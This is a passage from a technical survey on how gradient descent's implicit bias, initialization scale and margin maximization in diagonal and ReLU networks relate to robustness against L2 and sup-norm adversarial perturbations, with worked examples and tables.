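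Initialization scale changes the path of a two-layer diagonal network trained on three points in three dimensions. From a large initialization, the classifier first moves from the average labelled point to the L2 max-margin direction. It then follows the minimizers of Woodworth's function for decreasing μ until it reaches the L1 solution. From a small initialization, it heads more directly to the L1 solution. With an initialization scale of α = 100, the loss must fall to about 10⁻⁸⁷⁰⁰ before the classifier moves noticeably away from the L2 solution (μ = 0.5). Even with α = 1, getting close to the L1 solution (μ = 0.001) takes a loss of about 10⁻⁴³⁴.

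On another data set, where the L1 and L2 solutions have different support vectors, the classifier left this path when μ was about 0.04. With larger starting values, it stayed on the path somewhat longer, and Moroshko and colleagues leave open whether it would stay on it to the end with extremely large ones.

### What a realistic loss means for the sup-norm margin

For the one-signal data, we can combine the formula for μ with the calculation behind the earlier table. This assumes that all 100 training points have the same signed output, which is accurate to within roughly ten percent.

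| Starting scale α | Sup-norm margin at a training loss of 10⁻⁶ | Loss at which the margin reaches 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.031 | 10⁻¹⁰⁹⁰⁰⁰ |
| 1 | 0.033 | 10⁻¹¹⁰⁰ |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | above 0.1 |

The convolutional network that Soudry and colleagues trained for 4,000 epochs reached a training loss of 0.00003. A diagonal network that starts at α = 1 and stops at a similar loss still has almost exactly the sup-norm margin of the L2 solution, which is about three percent of the best possible. Training longer doesn't help in practice, because the loss would have to fall below about 10⁻³²³, the smallest positive value a standard 64-bit number can represent. Starting at α = 0.1 instead raises the margin more than tenfold at the same loss.

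These margins are inferred from the theorems, not measured. Woodworth and colleagues and Moroshko and colleagues plot the L1 norm of the weights against the starting scale, and this norm determines the sup-norm margin when the smallest signed output is fixed. On the three-point data set, Moroshko and colleagues measured how far training had to go before the L1 norm was within 5 percent of its minimum, which corresponds to 95 percent of the best sup-norm margin. The required log(1/ε) was proportional to α^L even for small α, and it was lower for deeper networks. This supports the scaling used in the table, but a data set of three points in three dimensions is weak evidence of how much margin is lost on realistic data.

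### Unequal starting values

If coordinate j starts at αc_j instead of α, lazy training multiplies its step size by c_j². Woodworth and colleagues show that for large α the limit minimizes the sum of w_j²/c_j², so coordinates that start larger get more weight. On the worst data point with 784 coordinates, the L2 solution has a sup-norm margin of 0.069. Lazy training reaches a margin of 0.28 if the parameters of the strong coordinate start three times as large as the others, but only 0.038 if they start a third as large. For small α, the starting proportions no longer matter in a two-layer network, and the limit is the L1 solution.

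The balance between the layers also matters. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues, 2021) studies two-layer networks whose layers may start at different values, again with the squared loss. If the two parameters of a coordinate start at u and v, the effective α² is (u² + v²)/2, not the product uv, so training is lazy if either layer starts large. On the one-signal data, starting both layers at 0.01 gives a margin of 0.78. Starting them at 1 and 0.0001 gives the same product, but the effective α is 0.71 and the margin is 0.031.

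Width has a similar effect. Woodworth and colleagues analyse a network in which every coordinate has k pairs of random parameters of typical size α. The products of these pairs partly cancel when summed, so the starting weights are of order α²√k, while the sum of the squared parameters is of order α²k. A wide network can therefore start with outputs close to zero and still train lazily.

For three or more layers, the starting proportions matter even when the starting values are vanishingly small. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, prove that the squared loss then leads to the exact fit that minimizes

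Σ (t_j⁺ w_j⁺ + t_j⁻ w_j⁻),

where w_j⁺ and w_j⁻ are the sizes of the positive and negative parts of w_j. In a standard two-layer network all the factors t are equal, which gives the ordinary L1 norm. In deeper networks they depend on the starting values. In a three-layer network whose layers all start near the same positive value c_j, the factor t_j⁺ is about 1/c_j.

When the initialization is vanishingly small, training activates coordinates one at a time, and the time each takes to grow is its factor t divided by the strength of its correlation with the remaining error. In the earlier example with the labelled points (1, 0, 0.45) and (0, 1, 0.45), the solution under the modified norm switches from the weights (1, 1, 0) to the third coordinate at a starting ratio of 1.11, the same ratio as in the calculation for the exponential loss. For weights that keep their starting sign, the modified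 norm also measures the damage from an attacker who may change coordinate j by up to t_jε, so the network is best protected against an attacker who can make larger changes to the coordinates that started small.

### Finite steps and mini-batches

Most of these results are for gradient flow. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) extends them to gradient descent with finite steps, with or without mini-batches, for diagonal networks of any depth with the squared loss. The weights converge to the solution of the same kind of minimization problem as for gradient flow, but with shifted starting values. The shift depends on the step sizes and the whole path of training, and vanishes as the steps become small. The paper's error bound is proportional to the step size, while an earlier analysis required exponentially small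 steps.

Matt and Stöger cite work showing that some common training choices, including label noise and large steps combined with mini-batches, have a similar effect to a smaller starting scale. These choices bring the network closer to the L1 solution, which would increase its sup-norm margin. These results also concern regression, so they don't directly give the loss that a classifier has to reach.

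### Lazy training in nonlinear networks

Lazily trained nonlinear networks can be vulnerable for another reason. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, study L2 attacks on two-layer ReLU networks of width m,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ a_s max(0, w_s·x),

with inputs of length 1. The output weights a_s are fixed at +1 or −1 at random, and the entries of each w_s start as independent Gaussian values with standard deviation 1. Training counts as lazy if every w_s stays within a distance C₀/√m of its start, where C₀ is a constant.

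For such a network, the output at a given input is bounded by a constant with high probability, but its gradient with respect to the input has a length of at least √d/4. The gradient changes little within a distance of order 1/√d, so a single step of that length along or against it changes the output by a constant amount, enough to flip the prediction. Training within the lazy region can't prevent this, because staying near initialization limits how much the output and the gradient can change. With high probability over the random initialization, every network in the lazy region, including adversarially trained ones, has a robust error of at least 90 percent on any distribution of unit-length inputs.

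Wang and colleagues don't analyse sup-norm attacks. But if the gradient's entries are of similar size, as they are at random initialization, the perturbation changes each coordinate by only about 1/d, while the input's coordinates are typically about 1/√d.

The theorem requires a width of at least d^2.4 and at most a constant times exp(d^0.24). If the unspecified constants are 1, no width satisfies both conditions until d reaches about three million. The evidence for inputs the size of small images is therefore experimental.

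Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, separate the effects of random initialization and training. They fit a quadratic function with unlimited data and measure sensitivity by the average squared L2 norm of the network's gradient with respect to its input, so their results also concern L2 perturbations. A lazily trained network is the sum of its random initial function and a learned linear correction. On average, its sensitivity equals that of the initial function plus that of a lazy model without the initial function. Both lazy models have the same test error, so comparing their test errors does not reveal the added sensitivity.

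The lazy model without the starting function is no more sensitive than the target function. How much sensitivity the starting function adds depends on its size relative to the target. In their experiments with 450 input coordinates, it adds about as much sensitivity as the target has when the target is large, and by their formula about 450 times as much when the target is 21 times smaller. A network whose starting outputs cancel, like the diagonal network of Woodworth and colleagues, has no starting function to add sensitivity. The argument by Wang and colleagues relies on the large gradient of a random start, so it does not directly cover such networks either.

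Wang and colleagues tested their theory on MNIST images of zeros and ones, resized to between 25 and 784 pixels. They stopped ordinary training as soon as any neuron's weights left the lazy region, and every network had a test error below 1 percent. The L2 perturbation needed to flip a prediction shrank like 1/√d, where d is the number of pixels, as the theory predicts. It was larger when the weights were allowed to move further.

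Wang and colleagues then trained networks adversarially, projecting the weights back into the lazy region after each step. With 1,000 neurons, robust accuracy dropped sharply to zero once the attack was slightly larger than 5/√d, which is 0.18 for 784 pixels. With a fixed attack of size 0.2, robust accuracy was zero when the weights had to stay close to their initial values. When the weights could move slightly further than 25/√m, the trained networks withstood every attack the researchers tried.

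## The margin that gradient descent maximizes in a nonlinear network

Like a diagonal network, a nonlinear network without biases eventually leaves the lazy regime if it fits the training data with the logistic or exponential loss, because its parameters grow without bound. As they grow, gradient descent increases a margin, as it does for a linear classifier. But this margin is the network's output relative to the size of its parameters, and is only loosely related to the distance between a training input and the decision boundary.

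### Homogeneous networks

Let θ be the list of all parameters of a network and f(θ; x) its output on input x. The network is homogeneous of order L if, for every positive number c,

f(cθ; x) = c^L f(θ; x).

A ReLU network without biases has this property, with L equal to its number of layers. The ReLU function max(0, u) passes a positive factor through unchanged, so each layer contributes one factor of c. Doubling all the weights of a three-layer network therefore multiplies its output by 8. Convolutions, max-pooling and biases in the first layer preserve homogeneity. Skip connections and biases in later layers break it, because they add terms that grow with a different power of c.

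Rescaling the parameters changes no prediction, so the signed outputs have to be measured relative to the size of θ. The parameter-space margin is

γ(θ) = (smallest y_n f(θ; x_n) over the training points) / ‖θ‖₂^L.

For a linear classifier with a single layer, L is 1 and γ is the Euclidean margin.

### Why training increases the margin

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that gradient flow increases a smoothed version of γ. With the exponential loss, summed over the training points, this version is

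log(1/loss) / ‖θ‖₂^L.

If there are N training points and the smallest signed output is q, the loss lies between exp(−q) and N exp(−q). The numerator of the smoothed margin is therefore between q − log N and q, so the smoothed margin is below γ by at most log N/‖θ‖₂^L. This gap goes to zero as ‖θ‖₂ grows.

The theorem applies from the moment the loss falls below 1, which guarantees that every training point is classified correctly. To see why the smoothed margin can't decrease after that, let g be the negative gradient of the loss. Gradient flow moves θ at velocity g, so the loss falls at the rate ‖g‖₂². Differentiating f(cθ; x) with respect to c at c = 1 shows that the inner product of θ with the parameter gradient of f is L f. With q_n for the signed output at training point n, this gives

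θ·g = L Σ q_n exp(−q_n) ≥ L · loss · log(1/loss).

The logarithm of the numerator, log(1/loss), grows at the rate ‖g‖₂²/(loss · log(1/loss)), which is at least L‖g‖₂²/(θ·g). The logarithm of the denominator grows at the rate L(θ·g)/‖θ‖₂². Subtracting the two,

growth rate of log(smoothed margin) ≥ L (‖g‖₂²/(θ·g) − (θ·g)/‖θ‖₂²) ≥ 0,

where the last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The two terms in brackets are equal only if g is parallel to θ, in which case the parameters grow without changing direction. Any change of direction therefore increases the smoothed margin. The exact margin γ can still fall for short periods.

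Lyu and Li also show that ‖θ‖₂ grows like (log t)^(1/L), so ‖θ‖₂^L grows like log t at every depth. They prove similar results for gradient descent with finite steps if the steps are small enough and the output is a smooth function of the parameters, which excludes ordinary ReLU networks.

*Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to steepest descent in any norm. Steepest descent in a given norm increases the margin relative to that norm of the parameters, as it does for linear classifiers.

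### Where the parameters end up

A growing margin need not reach its largest possible value. As for linear classifiers, maximizing γ is equivalent to minimizing the parameter norm subject to signed outputs of at least 1, because rescaling θ until the smallest signed output is 1 gives it the norm γ^(−1/L). Lyu and Li show that any direction the normalized parameters approach, even if only along a sequence of times, is the direction of a KKT point of this minimum-norm problem:

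θ = Σ λ_n y_n ∇f(θ; x_n), with λ_n ≥ 0, and λ_n = 0 wherever the signed output exceeds 1.

Here ∇f is the gradient with respect to the parameters. For a linear model it is the input x_n, and the condition reduces to the one for the L2 max-margin classifier. For a nonlinear network, if we treat the gradients ∇f(θ; x_n) at the limit as fixed features of the training points, θ points in the L2 max-margin direction for these features. But the features depend on θ, so other parameters could give a larger margin. This is why a KKT point need not be optimal, as in the diagonal networks whose parameters start at zero.

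The proof does not establish that the direction of θ converges. It shows that the squared speed at which the direction changes with respect to s = log‖θ‖₂ has a finite integral over s. A speed that falls like 1/s satisfies this condition, but the direction still travels an infinite distance. Lyu and Li construct a smooth homogeneous function on which the parameters circle forever.

Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, rule this out for networks built from linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers. They prove that the path of θ/‖θ‖₂ has finite length, using a technical condition that excludes functions with endless oscillations. The parameters therefore converge in direction, and each training point's signed output divided by ‖θ‖₂^L also converges. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, these normalized outputs levelled off in a version of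 the convolutional network AlexNet without biases and in DenseNet, which falls outside the theorem because it has biases and skip connections.

The limit can be far from what lazy training would produce. Ji and Telgarsky trained a two-layer network with 10,000 neurons on labelled points in the plane. Its decision boundary kept changing after the network had classified every point correctly, and did not come close to that of the max-margin classifier of the corresponding lazy model.

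They also give a condition under which the limiting margin is within 4ε of the largest possible one. It applies to two-layer networks with squared ReLU activations and fixed output signs, trained on inputs of length at most 1. At some time during training, the neurons of each sign must come within ε of every direction, and every neuron must be within ε of its own final direction. In d dimensions, covering all directions this closely takes a number of neurons exponential in d, so the condition is impractical for images.

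### From the parameters to the distance in input space

For linear networks, the bounds on the parameter norm from the section on depth translate γ into a distance. A fully connected linear network that computes the weights w has ‖θ‖₂² ≥ L‖w‖₂^(2/L). Raising both sides to the power L/2 gives ‖θ‖₂^L ≥ L^(L/2)‖w‖₂, and therefore

Euclidean margin ≥ L^(L/2) γ,

with equality when the parameters are the smallest that compute w. For a two-layer diagonal network, ‖θ‖₂² ≥ 2‖w‖₁, so

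sup-norm margin ≥ 2γ,

again with equality for the smallest parameters. The same quantity thus measures L2 distance in one architecture and sup-norm distance in the other.

This makes γ a poor basis for comparing architectures. On the labelled point (10, 1), the largest γ is 5.02 for a fully connected two-layer network and 5 for a diagonal one, but the classifiers that attain these values have sup-norm margins of 9.18 and 10, respectively.

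For a ReLU network, the output can't be written as w·x, but we can still bound how fast it changes. Let ‖W_k‖ be the square root of the sum of squared weights in layer k. If the input changes by δ, the first layer's output before the ReLU changes by W₁δ, whose length is at most ‖W₁‖‖δ‖₂. Applying the ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so the change entering the second layer is no longer than that. Repeating this for every layer gives

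|f(θ; x + δ) − f(θ; x)| ≤ ‖W₁‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖ ‖δ‖₂.

An attacker has to change the output by the whole signed output to reach the boundary. The inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means also bounds the product of the layer norms by (‖θ‖₂²/L)^(L/2). At every training point, therefore,

L2 distance to the boundary ≥ y f(θ; x)/(‖W₁‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖) ≥ L^(L/2) γ.

The product of the layer norms is a Lipschitz constant here, meaning that it limits how fast the function can change. *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2016) proves a version of the first inequality for several classes. It also gives tighter bounds by replacing each ‖W_k‖ with the layer's spectral norm, or the whole product with the largest spectral norm of the network's Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the input).

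The second inequality is nearly tight late in training. Gradient flow increases the squared norm of every layer at the same rate, so the layers end up with nearly equal norms, which makes the two means nearly equal. The first inequality can be very loose. Sokolić and colleagues consider square layers of width M with perpendicular rows of length 1. Such a layer preserves lengths, so its spectral norm is 1, but ‖W_k‖ is √M. For three layers of width 100, the bound based on layer norms is 1,000 times smaller than the one based on spectral norms. In a fully connected linear network, training removes this slack by aligning the layers. This is not guaranteed for a ReLU network, so an increase in γ raises the guaranteed distance but not necessarily the actual one. The actual distance can even be far below the largest achievable distance.

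Sup-norm attacks weaken the guarantee further. A perturbation that changes each of d coordinates by at most ε has an L2 norm of up to ε√d, so

sup-norm distance ≥ (L2 distance)/√d ≥ L^(L/2) γ/√d.

The factor √d is 28 for MNIST images and 55 for CIFAR-10 images. For a linear classifier, the ratio of the two distances depends on the weights. It is about 70 for the L2 solution of the one-signal model, where the maximum is 100.

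Coordinate descent on the same ReLU network would avoid the dependence on d. A sup-norm perturbation of size ε changes the output by at most ε times the sum, over all paths from an input coordinate to the output, of the product of the absolute weights along the path. This sum is at most the product of the layers' L1 norms, which is at most (‖θ‖₁/L)^L. The sup-norm distance to the decision boundary is therefore at least L^L times the margin relative to ‖θ‖₁, which coordinate descent increases, according to *Flavors of Margin*. This bound can also be very loose.

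### An experiment with very long training

Lyu and Li tested whether longer training makes a network more robust. They trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST by stochastic gradient descent without momentum, in batches of 100 images. The network had biases only in the first layer, which makes it homogeneous in its parameters.

With a constant step size of 0.01, the network fitted the training set after about 100 epochs, and the margin then grew slowly. The step size was therefore made roughly inversely proportional to the loss. After 10,000 epochs, the margin was about 0.0012, compared with 0.00018 for the constant step size. The loss became too small for standard 64-bit numbers, so the computation had to be rewritten to track it.

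They measured robustness at five stages of training with Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, a standard method at the time. The margins in the table are the smallest signed output divided by the product of the layer norms. With ten classes, the signed output is the output for the correct class minus the highest output among the other classes.

| Epochs | Training loss | Normalized margin | Test accuracy |
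| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000057 | 99.3% |
| 75 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000095 | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.00013 | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 0.00046 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 0.00118 | 99.1% |

On the training images, each later model withstood more attacks than the one before it for L2 perturbations smaller than about 0.3. For larger perturbations, the first four models kept this order, but the model trained for 10,000 epochs was at times no better than those trained for 75 to 935 epochs. On the test images, the models were almost indistinguishable for perturbations below about 0.2, and the first four again improved in order for larger ones. On both sets, the final model was clearly more robust than the first to the larger perturbations. Other attack settings gave similar curves.

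The experiment supports a link between longer training and L2 robustness, but the Lipschitz bound explains little of it. The margin grew about twentyfold, but robustness did not grow in proportion. Lyu and Li suggest that the network's local Lipschitz constant also changed during training. Even the final margin would guarantee protection only against L2 changes of about 0.001, and somewhat less in a convolutional network, where each filter acts on overlapping patches. The differences between the models appeared at perturbations hundreds of times larger. Most of the additional robustness required losses that ordinary training never reaches. Lyu and Li did not test sup-norm attacks.

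### How slowly the boundary moves

Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study this slowness in a network small enough to analyse completely. It has one input coordinate and two ReLU neurons,

f(x) = max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂),

and the training set consists of x = 1 with label +1 and x = −1 with label −1. Training adjusts the two weights and two biases to minimize the average exponential loss. With a single input coordinate, the L1, L2 and sup norms coincide, so the choice of norm plays no part in the result.

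The most robust boundary is at x = 0, a distance of 1 from both points. Once the loss is below 0.5, gradient flow converges in direction to (w₁, b₁, w₂, b₂) = (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5), which gives this boundary. Gradient descent has the same limit. But for almost every starting point with a loss below 0.5 and any constant step size up to 0.5, the gap between the boundary's distance to the nearest point and the best possible distance shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t.

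For linear classifiers, a rate of this kind follows from the slow growth of the weights. In a network with biases, the boundary could in principle move to the right place while the weights are still small, so the proof has to follow the boundary itself. After some training, each neuron is active on only one of the two points. Every update then adds the same amount to w₁ and b₁, so w₁ − b₁ stays fixed. Similarly, w₂ falls by as much as b₂ rises, so w₂ + b₂ stays fixed. The boundary is at

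x* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂).

The signed outputs at the two points, w₁ + b₁ and b₂ − w₂, both grow like log t and approach each other. The numerator of x* therefore tends to half the sum of the two fixed quantities, while the denominator grows like log t. Unless that sum is zero, the starting values cause an error in x* that shrinks only as the weights grow.

The following table shows the result of applying these update rules from the starting values w₁ = 2.8, w₂ = −0.4 and b₁ = b₂ = 0, with a step size of 0.1. Only the neurons' own weights and biases are trained, so the network is homogeneous of order 1.

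| Steps | Training loss | Parameter-space margin (largest possible: 1) | Distance to the boundary (largest possible: 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| 1 million | 10⁻⁵ | 0.985 | 0.91 |
| 1 billion | 10⁻⁸ | 0.994 | 0.94 |

With zero biases, the boundary starts in the best position, and training moves it away because the two weights differ in size. The parameter-space margin rises throughout training, even while the distance to the boundary falls. Smorodinsky and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error for starting weights in a range that includes these weights. The common He initialization, which draws weights at random and sets the biases to zero, falls in this range with constant probability.

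They also ran 10,000 simulations from He initialization. In 2,368 of them the loss fell below 0.5, which required w₁ to start positive and w₂ negative. According to their formula, the numerator of x* tends to at least 1 in absolute value in about a tenth of such runs. For a gap of 0.01, the denominator must then reach about 100, which takes more than 10⁴⁰ steps because it grows like log t.

Stopping early does little harm in this network, however. In the example above, the distance reaches 0.9 after about 330,000 steps. For any start with zero biases and weights of the right sign, the same update rules imply that the distance never falls below two-thirds of the best one. The theorem therefore rules out fast convergence to the exact optimum, but it does not show that a realistic training run leaves a network fragile. Smorodinsky and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that larger networks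 are unlikely to converge faster, because the same two-neuron dynamics can arise inside them.

Stopping far from the limit also need not hurt accuracy. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* cites a proof by Ohad Shamir that, long before a linear classifier gets close to the max-margin direction, its margin on most training points is large enough for it to generalize well. That result concerns unperturbed inputs, and a margin on most points doesn't guarantee one on the rest.

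Step sizes inversely proportional to the loss, like those of Lyu and Li, would speed up convergence in the two-neuron network. The signed outputs would then grow by a roughly constant amount per step, and the gap would shrink like 1/t. Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that such large steps can overshoot in nonlinear networks and permanently deactivate ReLU neurons, and that accelerated methods may not share the implicit bias of plain gradient descent.

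## When a larger parameter margin means a less robust classifier

For a single-layer linear classifier, the margin that gradient descent maximizes is a distance in input space, so training at least gives the best protection against L2 attacks on the training points. Nonlinear networks can lose even this protection, and in some cases the network with the larger parameter-space margin is many times easier to fool, whichever norm limits the attack.

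### Perpendicular inputs

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives an example with d training inputs in d dimensions. Input i has the value √d in coordinate i and zero elsewhere. Half of the inputs are labeled +1 and half −1. Any two inputs are √(2d) apart, so a boundary between the classes can be far from all of them.

Two networks fit these data. Each has d ReLU neurons, one per training input, and each neuron's output weight is the label of its input. In the network with biases, neuron j computes

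max(0, 2x_j/√d − 1),

and in the network without biases it computes

max(0, x_j/√d).

Both give a signed output of exactly 1 on every training input.

In the network with biases, neuron j is active only where x_j exceeds √d/2. Only neuron i is active on training input i. Switching it off or switching on another neuron takes a change of √d/2, so no shorter perturbation can flip the prediction.

In the network without biases, the other d − 1 neurons receive exactly zero on training input i. They are silent, but each is on the edge of its active region, and the slightest increase in its coordinate switches it on. Take an input with label +1 and add 4/√d to each of the d/2 coordinates that belong to inputs with label −1. Each of the corresponding neurons then outputs 4/d, and together they subtract 2 from the network's output, which falls from 1 to −1. The perturbation has an L2 length of

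(4/√d) × √(d/2) = 2√2 ≈ 2.83,

whatever d is. For d = 784, it changes 392 coordinates by 0.14 each, while the input's own nonzero coordinate is 28. Half of the perturbation already brings the output to zero. The network with biases withstands any change shorter than 14.

The network without biases has shorter weight vectors, and its squared parameters sum to d + 1, compared with 2d + 4 for the other network. Multiplying each neuron's incoming weights and bias by a constant and dividing its output weight by the same constant leaves the function unchanged. The constants that minimize the sums reduce them to 2√d and about 2d + 4, which widens the gap. For d = 784, the sums are then 56 and about 1,572.

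Merging neurons makes the parameters smaller still. One neuron per class is enough, with weights 0.75/√d on the coordinates of its own class, weights −0.25/√d on those of the other class, and a bias of 0.25. This two-neuron network meets the KKT conditions for minimizing the parameter norm, so it is a possible limit of gradient flow.

| Network (d = 784) | Sum of squared parameters | Parameter-space margin | L2 distance the Lipschitz bound guarantees | Actual L2 distance | Actual sup-norm distance |
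| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 784 neurons with biases | 1,572 | 0.0006 | 0.0013 | 14 | 14 |
| 784 neurons without biases | 56 | 0.018 | 0.036 | 1.41 | 0.071 |
| two neurons | 2.4 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.036 |

As the margin grows, the guaranteed distance increases but the actual distance decreases. A bias of −1 keeps a neuron safely inactive, but it adds as much to the parameter norm as the neuron's output weight does. It doesn't increase the margin, because the margin depends only on the outputs at the training points, where a neuron on the edge of its active region contributes zero, just like one far outside it.

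### The theorem on two-layer ReLU networks

Vardi and colleagues prove that this happens for a family of data sets. Suppose there are m training inputs of length √d in d dimensions, each class makes up at least a fixed share c of them, and m is at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest absolute inner product between two different inputs. Then for any two-layer ReLU network at a KKT point of the minimum-norm problem, there is a single vector z, with L2 length at most a constant times √(d/m)/c, that can flip the prediction on every training input. Subtracting z from the inputs with label +1 and adding it to those with label −1 does this. By a theorem of Lyu and Li, gradient flow ends up at such a KKT point once it classifies every training point correctly.

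The classifier is vulnerable even to L2 attacks, so the vulnerability does not come from a mismatch between the L2 norm and the sup norm. It is at least as vulnerable to sup-norm attacks of the same size, because the sup norm of a vector never exceeds its L2 norm. When the inputs lie along the axes, z changes m coordinates by equal amounts, so its sup norm is √m times smaller than its L2 norm.

The length of z depends on how many inputs the condition allows. If the inputs are almost perpendicular and m is proportional to d, the length of z stays constant as d grows, while the inputs have length √d. For inputs drawn at random from the sphere, the theorem allows only about √d/log d of them, and z has length roughly d^(1/4). In both cases a robust network exists. If no inner product between two different inputs exceeds κd, for some κ below 1, a network with one neuron per input classifies all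 of them correctly and withstands every L2 perturbation of length up to (1 − κ)√d/4.

The proof shows why training can't find this robust network. At a KKT point, each neuron's incoming weights are a weighted sum of training inputs. If the neuron's output weight is positive, the coefficients are nonnegative on inputs with label +1 and nonpositive on inputs with label −1. If it is negative, the signs are reversed. Since z is a multiple of the sum of all training inputs, each multiplied by its label, subtracting it lowers the input to every positive neuron and raises the input to every negative one. Inactive neurons could block the attack if they were far from their active regions, but the KKT conditions also set each bias to the sum of the same coefficients, so no neuron can be far from active on any training input. In the robust network for perpendicular inputs, the weights of neuron j are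 2/d times training input j, so the conditions would require a bias of 2/d, but the actual bias is −1.

The theorem does not depend on the network's width or starting point. The vector z depends only on the training set, so it fools every network that training might converge to. This fits the common observations that one perturbation can fool a network on many inputs and that a perturbation made for one network often fools another.

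The limit on m is so strict that even the example with perpendicular inputs exceeds it about threefold. Vardi and colleagues extend the theorem to larger data sets in which the points with the smallest signed output meet the conditions, but they then prove only that the perturbation works on those points. They also tested larger sets, with random labels and inputs drawn from the sphere in 100 to 1,000 dimensions. With up to d^1.5 training inputs, at least 92 percent ended up within 10 percent of the smallest signed output, and one perturbation much shorter than √d flipped the predicted class of all of these. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. The networks were trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, and random labels give a network nothing to learn about new inputs, so the experiment covers only memorized points.

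### Clusters, and a different activation

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* that when data fall into clusters with nearly uncorrelated means, gradient flow produces two-layer ReLU networks that generalize well but are vulnerable to small L2 perturbations, even though robust networks that fit the data exist.

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, trace the weakness to what the neurons learn. In their model the inputs come from K Gaussian clusters whose centres are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and each class consists of several clusters. They conjecture that a ReLU network with small starting values learns only the average direction of each class. Up to scale, it then computes

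max(0, sum of the projections of x on the positive centres) − max(0, the same sum for the negative centres).

This classifier is accurate on new inputs when the clusters are tight, but an L2 perturbation slightly longer than 1/√K can make it misclassify them. A linear classifier does equally well, because the shortest vector in the convex hull of K perpendicular unit vectors has length 1/√K. The ReLU network gains nothing from being nonlinear, although it could represent a far more robust function.

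Their remedy is to change the activation. A neuron with incoming weights w and output weight v contributes

v · max(0, w·x)^p / ‖w‖₂^(p−1)

to the output. For p = 1 this is an ordinary ReLU neuron. For larger p and inputs of length 1, it is a ReLU neuron whose output shrinks by the factor cos^(p−1) of the angle between w and x, so a neuron responds weakly to inputs it does not point at. If the neurons learn the individual centres, the network computes the sum of the p-th powers of the positive projections on the positive centres, minus the same sum for the negative centres. For p of at least 2, this classifier withstands L2 attacks of almost √2/2 ≈ 0.71, however many clusters there are.

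For example, with 100 clusters, 50 in each class, a perturbation of length 0.1 from a positive centre, spread evenly over the 50 negative centres, raises the projection onto each of them by 0.014. In the ReLU classifier, these projections add up to 0.71, which cancels most of the output of 1. With p = 3, the projections are cubed, and the 50 cubes add up to 0.00014.

The exponent also changes which solution has the smallest parameters. Suppose one neuron has to produce an output of 1 at each of k centres by pointing in their average direction. The cosine of its angle to each centre is 1/√k, so the product of |v| and ‖w‖₂ must be k^(p/2). With a separate neuron for each centre, the products add up to k, whatever the value of p. For k = 50, that total is 50, while the product for the single averaging neuron is about 7 at p = 1 and 354 at p = 3. The two are equal at p = 2, and above that the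 network with separate neurons, which is more robust, has the smaller parameters.

Min and Vidal proved how robust the two idealized classifiers are, but not that training reaches them. Training did reach them in simulations with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, for both p = 1 and p = 3. Min and Vidal also trained networks, from ordinary starting values, to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Networks with larger p were more robust to sup-norm attacks and slightly more accurate, but their neurons did not learn individual digits, so the theory only partly explains this result.

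Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) later proved, in *Feature Averaging*, that gradient descent on the logistic loss, from a small start and with the output weights fixed, makes every neuron of a ReLU network an average of cluster centres. Their remedy keeps the ReLU but changes the labels, so that the network learns to tell all the clusters apart, not just the two classes. The two-class classifier derived from this network withstands attacks of the largest possible order of size, which does not shrink as the number of clusters grows. This requires someone to know the clusters and label them.

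Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, proved the other half of the conjecture. For p above 2 and tight enough clusters, gradient flow without adversarial training reaches a classifier that withstands L2 attacks of almost √2/2. No classifier can withstand attacks of size √2/2, because centres of opposite classes are only √2 apart. The proof uses the squared loss and requires that, for every centre, some neuron starts clearly closer to it than to the other centres of its class. Random starting values don't meet this condition in high dimensions, though training from them also worked in the simulations. In an experiment with 20 clusters, a four-layer ReLU network, a tanh network and a linear classifier all failed to find a robust solution, while the network with p = 3 came close to the optimum.

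### Parameters that grow at different rates

The theorems so far assume a homogeneous network, which excludes skip connections, normalization layers and biases in later layers. *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues, 2022) covers most networks with such components by assuming a weaker property, quasi-homogeneity. A network is quasi-homogeneous if multiplying each parameter θ_i by c^(λ_i) multiplies the output by c, where the rates λ_i may differ. In a two-layer ReLU network with biases, for example, the bias of the output layer can have rate 1 and all other parameters rate 1/2. If the last hidden layer has normalized outputs, the weights and bias of the final layer have rate 1 and all earlier parameters have rate 0.

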